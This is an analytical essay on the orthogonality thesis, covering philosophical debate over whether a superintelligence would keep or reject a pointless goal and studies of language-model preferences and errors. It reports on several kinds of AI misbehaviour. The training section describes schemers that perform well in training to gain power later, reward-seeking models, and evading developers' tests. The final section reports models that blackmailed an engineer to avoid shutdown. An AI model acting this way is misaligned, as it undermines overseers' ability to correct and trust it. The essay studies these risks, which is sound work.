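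How much a machine would change its goal depends on the other agents in its environment. Miller and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the machine is by far the most powerful agent, it does not have to care how others treat it and will probably keep its goal. If a few others are powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes, and its intelligence will affect which ones. If competition is fierce, it may give up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever helps it survive.

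Miller and colleagues consider the competitive case in a January 2020 draft. Many machines need the same limited resources, all have the same technology, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each day they meet in random pairs, and a machine gains more from these meetings the more weight its utility function gives to being a good partner. If one machine gives this 50% of the weight, a rival can do better with 51%, and so on until almost nothing remains of the machines' original goals. They could stop the process by agreeing on a limit, but each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The argument is coherent, but it assumes a very harsh world, so it gives little reason to expect the same of a superintelligence that has no equals.

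Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish a strong and a weak form of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong form, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in every environment. In the weak form, each such pair can exist in some environment. Yudkowsky uses the same labels differently, for claims about how much difficulty a goal adds to designing a mind. The examples about alliances and threats count only against Miller and colleagues' strong form. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser remains possible, but it might not keep that goal among rivals who could read its code.

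### Whether there is a fixed goal to keep

These arguments assume that the machine has a definite final goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why an advanced AI should have one. Writers on AI risk often picture a machine with a "wrapper", a single unchanging goal that determines which of its abilities it uses and when. But the goal does not supply those abilities, just as wanting to maximise paperclips does not teach anyone how to win at chess. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a wrapper, and people's goals change throughout their lives, often with their approval. Goal-content integrity explains why a machine with a wrapper would keep it, but not how the machine came to have one.

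Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, answered that goals may start out unstable and become stable because stable agents get more done. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human Alice therefore has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Both can see that stability would help without already having a stable goal, though they disagree about which goal should become permanent.

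Bensinger's argument works best for goals that alternate. An agent that switches back and forth wastes effort undoing its own work, and a more stable arrangement would end that waste. A person who loves spaceships at eight and physics at thirty does not waste effort this way, though the eight-year-old might have objected to the change. And if Alice and the werewolf do compromise, the result will be more complicated than either of their original goals.

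The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a different answer. He thinks that learning systems acquire many values, which apply in different situations and develop as the system meets new situations. Adding a value can serve the values a system already has. For example, someone who believes in being kind and not stealing may find that these rules do not help much in choosing a charity. They might consider utilitarianism, which does help but also has implications for theft. Their older values then give them reason to modify the new principle, restrict it to questions about charity, or reject it. Pope thinks this process resembles moral philosophy, and expects something similar in most systems that can acquire values.

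Another reply in the same discussion is that consistent decision-making pushes minds towards a fixed goal. To have a large effect on the world, an agent's actions have to add up instead of cancelling out, so the more it achieves, the more it will look like something that maximises a utility function. Some people who find this convincing expect that even an AI without a fixed goal would eventually give itself one, or build another AI that had one. But the person who replied also said that the argument was "very much not a theorem", and mentioned agents that aim for a good enough result and have no reason to become maximisers.

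The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not settle whether an agent would keep its objective, because they concern its preferences at one time. An agent could satisfy them on Monday, learn something, and satisfy them on Tuesday with a different utility function. Pope accepts that a system made of many values might, through negotiation among them, come to act as though it had a single utility function. If so, he and Bensinger disagree less about whether a very capable mind would end up acting this way than about what it would value, since a compromise among hundreds of values would be very different from a count of paperclips.

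### Which motivations training favours

More recent work approaches the question through training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to behaviour that training rewards. Its example is a coding model that earns reward by passing tests and by pleasing a second model that grades its work. Three kinds of motivation would lead to the highest reward:

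- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want influence over how the model behaves once people put it to use.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and perform well in training so that they will later have the power to get it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as wanting to pass tests when there are tests, that together produce the right behaviour.

All three can behave identically during training, so good results there do not show which one the developers have. A model with the intended motivation may do worse than any of the three. For example, a model whose goal is to write correct code will fail a faulty test that a model whose goal is reward will find a way to pass.

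Training could therefore produce a superintelligence with a simple long-term objective, but high reward alone does not make this outcome more likely than the others. The essay discusses several other influences. A single general goal may take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than a long list of habits, and it can guide the model in situations that the habits do not cover. Habits are faster, though, because a schemer has to work out each time why passing a test will eventually help it make paperclips. If developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, one narrow motivation for each might be enough to earn high reward.

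Training can also change a goal without the agent's consent. A schemer that wants paperclips pursues reward throughout training, so it never needs the part of itself that would pursue paperclips at the expense of reward. That part might gradually disappear, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake. Goal-content integrity gives the schemer a reason to prevent this, but it could do so only if it understood its own training well enough.

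Developers' tests could also select for schemers by removing models that want only reward, unless developers have some other way to detect schemers. Developers can sincerely offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants only reward will accept, and the developers can then retrain it. A capable schemer will decline, because it wants to reach the stage where it has real influence.

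*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on what advanced AIs want. Human motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to evolution, and the follow-up predicts that AI motives will keep changing during use, especially if models gain better memory and more control over their own learning. An AI that began as a kludge of many small motivations would have no single objective to defend at that stage, and those motivations might support quite different changes.

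## Whether a superintelligence would reject a pointless objective

A paperclip maximiser that judges every change by the number of paperclips has a reason to keep its goal. But people can ask whether a goal is worth having, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at this, so it might decide that making paperclips was pointless and stop. If every superintelligence would reject obviously pointless goals in this way, the orthogonality thesis would be false for those goals.

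### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this idea to criticise the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

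The conclusion is that superintelligent AI puts humanity's existence at risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the broad ability that people have and a superintelligence would have more of. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, premise 2 covers only part of what the machine can do, and the rest might include the ability to question its goal.

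Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and revise it, and a mind that outperforms people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it poses no threat because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle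 to win the war. A machine that could widen its view like the general could presumably also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to suppose that the machine's insight would stop just short of this.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that every mental skill, including ethical reasoning, can serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would. But a paperclip maximiser would judge any goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the goal it had.

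Häggström also denies that the limit on the machine's insights is arbitrary. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, but it would not believe all of them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Its intelligence would lead the machine to reject this claim.

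This reply depends on defining "better" by the machine's own goal. Müller and Cannon evidently mean that some goals are better than others regardless of what an agent wants. Their dispute with Häggström is therefore less about kinds of intelligence than about whether any goals are better in this sense, and whether that would motivate a machine that wanted something else.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that another goal was worthier by some more fundamental measure, and switch to it. Häggström answered, much as in Hume's dilemma, that such a machine's real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

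### Pain on future Tuesdays

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can argue that a superintelligence would discover these truths by reasoning rather than observation, as it discovers truths of mathematics. It would learn that happiness is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. The comparison with mathematics is weak because a careful reasoner can often expose a mathematical error by deriving a contradiction from it, but wanting as many paperclips as possible leads to no contradiction.

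In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a preference that seems irrational even though it involves no mistake about the facts. A man cares in the normal way about everything he will experience, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that the names of the days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. If he is irrational, then some final goals are irrational, and turning the world into paperclips might be one of them.

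Bostrom answers that the man may be irrational but still intelligent in the sense the orthogonality thesis uses. Similarly, he argues that even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, an intelligent agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

Petersen doubts that anyone can separate planning from goals so neatly, and uses a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and try to escape. Petersen concludes that Hortense works against herself, and that she in effect changes her final goals twice a week. By Bostrom's own account, an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent such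 changes, so Hortense is a poor planner.

Street notes that Hortense could avoid this trouble by paying for the anaesthetic. If the anaesthetic costs $200 and the thugs charge $500, it is also the cheaper way to make sure the surgery goes ahead. A good planner with Hortense's preferences might therefore behave much like anyone else.

Hortense's problem comes from the change in her preferences at midnight. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell says that such a fundamental change complicates the case, and proposes another way to understand it. Street argues that someone could be coherently indifferent to future Tuesdays. She imagines a person who still feels pain on Tuesdays but minds it no more than the Buddha would. Petersen accepts that this person is coherent, but says their goal is no longer strange, because they are always avoiding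 the distress that pain normally causes.

A strange goal can be coherent without any such explanation. Suppose a machine has a fixed utility function that subtracts one unit for each unit of damage to the machine, except on Tuesdays. On Monday it prefers 50 units of damage on Tuesday to 1 unit on Wednesday. On Tuesday it still gives that day's damage no weight, so it has no reason to reverse its choice. The exception is as arbitrary as Hortense's, but the machine's preferences don't conflict from one day to the next. A paperclip maximiser also wants paperclips every day, so Street's version of Parfit's case gives it no reason to change its goal.

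### From coherence to ethics

Petersen uses Hortense as a step towards arguing that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone making it so. Some Kantian philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued that an agent becomes ethical simply by seeking a consistent policy for acting. Allan Gibbard objected that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that this objection makes Korsgaard's view highly controversial, so his own argument also relies on some beliefs about personal identity that he expects any superintelligence to have.

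A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Software can also copy or divide itself, so a superintelligence would see no sharp difference between a future self and a separate descendant if both carry on its goal. Petersen calls both of them successors and applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine's designers aimed it at a goal just as it aims its successors, so their intentions help determine its goal. A machine built to make paperclips would see that people want clips that can hold paper.

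The designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former boss at an office supply store. But other people's goals would have shaped the scientist's, and Petersen argues that the machine would find no sharp line between the goals it should consider and those it could ignore. It would end up trying to fit everyone's goals together as coherently as possible, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

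These additions do not seem to give Caligula a reason to abandon his goal. It already treats everyone alike, because a unit of suffering counts the same whoever feels it. If he learns that people are not deeply different from one another, he has no reason to care less about causing pain. At most, he should count his own suffering as a success too. The goal of maximising paperclips does not involve persons, so discoveries about personal identity leave it unchanged.

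The step from successors to predecessors is also weak. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to control its successors' goals, because successors with other goals would make fewer paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt its designers' goals. It could understand exactly what they wanted and disregard it, as a woman can understand why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still become a musician.

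Petersen's argument works best for a machine that has not yet settled what its goal is. Such a machine has to fill in the details, and its designers' purposes are an obvious source. Petersen admits that the argument does not cover a goal simple enough to specify in advance, as a count of precisely defined paperclips might be. He gives a chance of about 30% that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

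### Knowing what is right without caring

A superintelligence might understand ethics better than any human and still make paperclips. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis on this basis. The thesis is about final goals, so it does not imply that a superintelligence would be bad at moral reasoning. But if the machine's only final goal were to make paperclips, it would normally have no motive to act on its moral conclusions or to change its goal to fit them.

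Dung is responding partly to the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, developers might be unable to remove a machine's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its intelligence. Dung points out that this would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely by default, but not impossible.

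Armstrong offers some counterevidence from the history of science. Charles Darwin was humane, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii did things Armstrong considers evil. But all three had human brains and human-level intelligence, so they are weak evidence about what would happen far above that level.

An obvious objection to Dung is that people do reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung replies that people's final goals may be their basic biological drives, and that nobody decides through reflection to stop wanting food or oxygen. Hunger strikers override their hunger for a cause, but they do not reason it away. But this is a much narrower sense of "final goal" than usual. Many people care about justice or knowledge for its own sake, and their reasons for doing so can change. Dung also replies, more cautiously, that whatever is true of people, the process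 that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning, as when developers choose what to reward.

Yudkowsky explains how a paperclip maximiser could be extremely intelligent without ever assessing its goal. It only needs to answer factual questions. Even when it rewrites its own code, it predicts how many paperclips the new code will lead to, without considering whether the code is justified. If it takes a person apart for raw materials, it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it does not evaluate lives.

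Müller and Cannon could reply that a mind this capable would surely ask at some point whether its goal is justified. It might well ask, for example to predict what a philosopher will say. But the answer would be one more fact about the world, and would change the machine's plans only if it affected the number of paperclips. Häggström gives the example of a machine that realises that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. It can be certain of this and not care, much as an atheist can work out what a religious law forbids without feeling bound by it.

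On this account, the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally good. Making paperclips may be objectively worthless, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody could learn whether it is by watching a paperclip maximiser.

### Moral theories that conflict with the thesis

Philosophers disagree about how moral beliefs are connected to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Externalists think that a person can make such a judgement and have no motivation to act on it. Internalism might seem to show that a superintelligence would have to act on any moral truths it discovered.

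Dung argues that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might know a great deal about ethics and give others excellent moral advice, but feel no pull to follow any of it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person exists, and would say only that the professor's statements about what people ought to do are not genuine moral judgements. A superintelligence could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that the announcement was insincere, but Dung observes that this is not reassuring.

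Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. A motive can also be outweighed, so a machine could feel some reluctance to kill but want paperclips more. Bostrom notes that even if beliefs alone can sometimes motivate, a strong enough standing desire could move an agent to do almost anything.

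| View | Could a superintelligence still maximise paperclips? |
|---|---|
| There are no objective moral truths | Yes |
| There are moral truths, but intelligence alone does not reveal them | Yes |
| An agent can know moral truths and be unmoved | Yes |
| Moral judgements motivate only agents that meet some further condition | Yes, if the machine does not meet it |
| Sincere moral judgements always provide some motivation | Yes, if it makes none or wants paperclips more |
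| Every sufficiently intelligent agent learns the moral truths and acts on them | No, unless they favour making paperclips |

Häggström calls the last view the Moral Realism Tall Order, because several disputed claims have to be true together. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% did so for internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Even those who hold both views need not believe that moral truths would motivate every possible mind.

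The planner that accepts any utility function is a problem for the Tall Order. If its utility function counts paperclips, it would choose the policy with the highest expected number of paperclips, even if its model of the world contained every moral truth. A defender of the Tall Order could say the planner does not really understand these truths, but this would not change what it does. The defender could instead say no practical machine could work this way and be superintelligent. This is a claim about computation, and moral realism alone does not establish it.

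Even if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence might end up with a simple objective. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that discovered this might stop making paperclips and turn all available matter, including people, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Its new objective would be less pointless than the old one, but possibly no more complicated. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep one galaxy, such as the Milky Way, and let almost everything else become hedonium.

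Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine that reflects on its goal over time could settle on almost any goal, whereas if the Tall Order is right, it can settle only on the one that morality requires. There might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, and designers could choose among them by starting the machine close to a good one. Making paperclips might or might not be one of these stable goals.

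### Values as a guide to what is relevant

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argued that no practical intelligence could keep its knowledge separate from its values. In animals the two evolved together because both helped with survival. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Eyes and brains pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore everything else, so an animal's values determine what it notices and learns.

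Heylighen thinks artificial minds need values for the same reason. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences to consider, and the real world offers far more possibilities. A machine that had to work out every consequence before applying its utility function would never finish. Heylighen calls this the frame problem. He argues that language models avoid it because they have learned from human writing which steps are plausible, and have learned human values along with them. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not suggest using human flesh. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that forcing any machine to serve a single utility function would make it less intelligent.

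The evolutionary part of this argument shows that knowledge and values did not separate in animals, but it does not show that they cannot. No animal evolved wheels, yet people build cars that use them. Heylighen's claim that separation is impossible therefore depends on the frame problem.

The frame problem rules out a machine that examines every possibility, but a machine can ignore irrelevant ones without having human values. AlphaZero looks at only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves in chess, because it has learned from playing against itself which moves tend to lead to a win. Its judgements of relevance depend on a value, as Heylighen says they must, but that value is winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which plans tend to lead to paperclips. It could also use what people have written about factories and metals, as engineers would if aliens paid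 them for every clip.

Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that shortcuts learned there would not work in an open one. A count of paperclips may indeed provide too little information for a machine to learn about weather, law and people. If so, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably have to learn about the world in some other way first, perhaps from human writing, and might pick up human values as it did. This makes such a machine less likely to arise, but does not show that one is impossible.

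Heylighen also argues that a maximiser could never list everything that might get in its way, from hurricanes to termites. But it doesn't need a complete list. People run paperclip factories without one, and a superintelligence would only have to plan better than they do.

His own account of language models suggests that a model can have knowledge without having good values. He says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, and that users sometimes get around this training. A model that complies with such a request uses its knowledge to serve a harmful goal. Learning from human writing may make harmful answers less common, but it has not eliminated them.

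Heylighen also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour the agents that copied themselves most. These might evolve values that conflict with human ones, and so compete with people for electricity, for example. They would have values that guide their attention, as he thinks every intelligence must, but a drive to make as many copies as possible could be as pointless, from a human point of view, as a drive to make paperclips.

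## What current AI models show about goals and capability

Researchers can't yet test what a superintelligence would value, but they can test whether language models look more like maximisers of one objective as they become more capable. These tests are evidence about how likely a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is, not about whether one is possible. Two of the studies seem to conflict. One found that larger models have more consistent preferences, and the other found that larger models sometimes make less consistent mistakes.

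### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

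A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose both variances are 0.5. The model then chooses x half the time if the means are equal, about 84% of the time if the mean for x is higher by 1, and about 98% of the time if it is higher by 2. Researchers fit the means and variances to the model's answers, then use them to predict comparisons left out of the fitting.

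These predictions became steadily more accurate as models became more capable, and circular preferences became rarer. If a model answered every question by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The fitted utility functions are more informative than Shah's construction, which fits any behaviour and predicts nothing. The fit could have failed, because no ranking can match the answers of a model that often chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted functions give some meaning to the phrase "its utility function", at least for a system that acts as if it were maximising one.

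Consistent choices alone don't show that a model cares about the outcomes. A program that always chose the description with more letters would also rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same, which a rule about letters could not explain.

Larger models also followed the expected utility formula more closely, in that the utility they gave to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance if there are many paintings, but a perfect maximiser of the fitted function would do it every time.

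Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. The model therefore contains some information about the ranking, but the probes do not show that the model uses this information to choose its actions, as an explicit maximiser would.

### What the fitted functions contain

A paperclip maximiser would rank the 500 outcomes by how many paperclips each was likely to lead to. The fitted functions are instead tables of 500 means and 500 variances, for outcomes involving kayaks, carbon taxes, asteroid impacts and jobs at McDonald's. A shorter rule might produce such a table, but a good fit is no evidence that one does.

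When the outcomes in the tables were amounts of the same good, such as lives saved in one country, utility usually followed a simple logarithmic curve. Going from 10 to 20 then adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200, so these models value each extra unit less than the last, unlike a machine with U = n. By comparing the curves for different countries, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

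One experiment suggests that larger models are in some respects less like maximisers of a fixed objective than smaller ones. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models.

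Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + n/12 if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,800 in a year, which is worth $900 to it. But it prefers $1,800 in six years, worth about $257, to $1,000 in five years, worth about $167. If it applies the same curve again after five years, it will take the $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, since one of their two options was always immediate. They interpret the curve as showing that models give considerable weight to the distant future.

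The researchers also gave models descriptions of futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more, especially when the reversed preference was a strong one. This resembles goal-content integrity, but the models were only comparing descriptions, and the researchers say the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The fitted preferences were not hard to change. After training on about 10,000 questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with a simulated citizens' assembly on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%.

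### Option order and the missing third answer

One objection is that a model's choice may depend on which option comes first. GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and again when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Treating the conflicting answers as a 50–50 split also made the fitted functions predict other choices better.

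This is a good reply to the claim that the answers are meaningless, but it does not establish indifference, because Thornley's preferential gaps would produce the same pattern. His test of adding a small bonus, here a few dollars on top of the $3,000, could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 language models were asked to state their preferences and could also answer that they had none or that it depends, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. The paper concludes that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to a difficult moral question, and models might give it less often if the choice were between a kayak and a flat in New York. But a test that accepts only "A" or "B" cannot show that a model's preferences are complete, because the model has no way to answer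 that it cannot rank the two options.

Sensitivity to wording is a less serious problem for the original study. The rankings stayed similar when its researchers added spelling mistakes, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or placed the question after long passages of code. But these checks covered mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two rankings of many outcomes can be similar overall even if many closely ranked pairs swap places.

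The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The small Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, so a good fit does not require an especially capable model.

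However, the same paper found a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. This gap matters more for the paperclip maximiser than the wording of the questions does. A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because its objective determines what it does, whereas a ranking might predict little beyond what a model picks from a list.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. Its tests include asking the model which of two jokes is funnier, sometimes after telling it that it is a professional comedian. Judging jokes is only loosely related to having goals, but the result suggests that a single ranking can predict most choices and still describe the model's preferences incompletely.

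### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. A model that pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same way again and again. A model that is simply unreliable should fail in a different way each time. To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

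error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. This measure is unrelated to coherence in the sense of satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory.

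Suppose two models repeatedly answer 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and both are wrong 40% of the time. The first gives the same answer every time it attempts a question, and gets 40 questions wrong. The second is wrong on 40% of its attempts at every question, with its wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. We can record each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct answer. Each wrong answer then has an error of 2, so both models have an average error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

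The first model's answers never vary, so all its error is bias. The second model's answers to each question average 0.6 for the correct option and 0.133 for each of the other three, so its bias² is 0.4² + 3 × 0.133² ≈ 0.21. The rest of its error is variance.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered answers | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

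Asking the second model many times and taking its most common answer would almost always give the right result, but repeating the question would not help with the first model. The first model does not necessarily have a hidden goal, because it might just have learned 40 false facts.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software. In every setting, the models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

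Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has become muddled. When the researchers instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

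In the Qwen3 family, which the researchers tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

A model can become more incoherent and more reliable at the same time. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the total error halves from 0.50 to 0.25. But incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, rises from 40% to 60% because variance falls proportionally less than bias². Something like this happened on the hardest questions.

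The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. This is a simplified version of a system that learns to pursue one simple objective. Larger networks got closer to the target, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

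Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail on complex tasks more often through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that systems that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible systems that change over time. This is a weak reason, because developers do not choose systems at random. Almost no arrangement of steel beams is a bridge, but engineers build bridges regularly. Hägele and colleagues recognise that effort matters, and say only that nobody should expect AI to become an optimiser without a lot of it.

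Another reason is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The paper's own results suggest one possible correction. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging 16 answers from the second model in the example above would reduce its incoherence from 73% to about 15%. A superintelligence made of many copies could average their answers before it acted, but this would not correct an action it had already taken and could not undo.

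The measurements also depend on what counts as the right answer. Suppose a superintelligence makes paperclips very effectively, with occasional random slips. Its errors would be mostly variance when measured against the number of paperclips it could have made, but almost entirely bias when measured against what people wanted. The researchers believe there was no meaningful difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted in the study's tasks. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink. A superintelligence might come to pursue a badly chosen simple objective in this way, but these experiments do not test that possibility.

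### Why both studies can be right

*Utility Engineering* measures a model's stated preferences among outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it tries to repair the same software.

The two groups also treated random variation differently. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers before fitting a utility function, to find the preference behind the variation, while Hägele and colleagues measured the variation itself. Neither group looked for a short objective. The first study produced a long table of utilities, and in the second the researchers chose the target themselves.

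### Values taught in prose

If developers can give a model lasting values by explaining them, a superintelligence is less likely to end up with a pointless objective by accident. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

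The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choices, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

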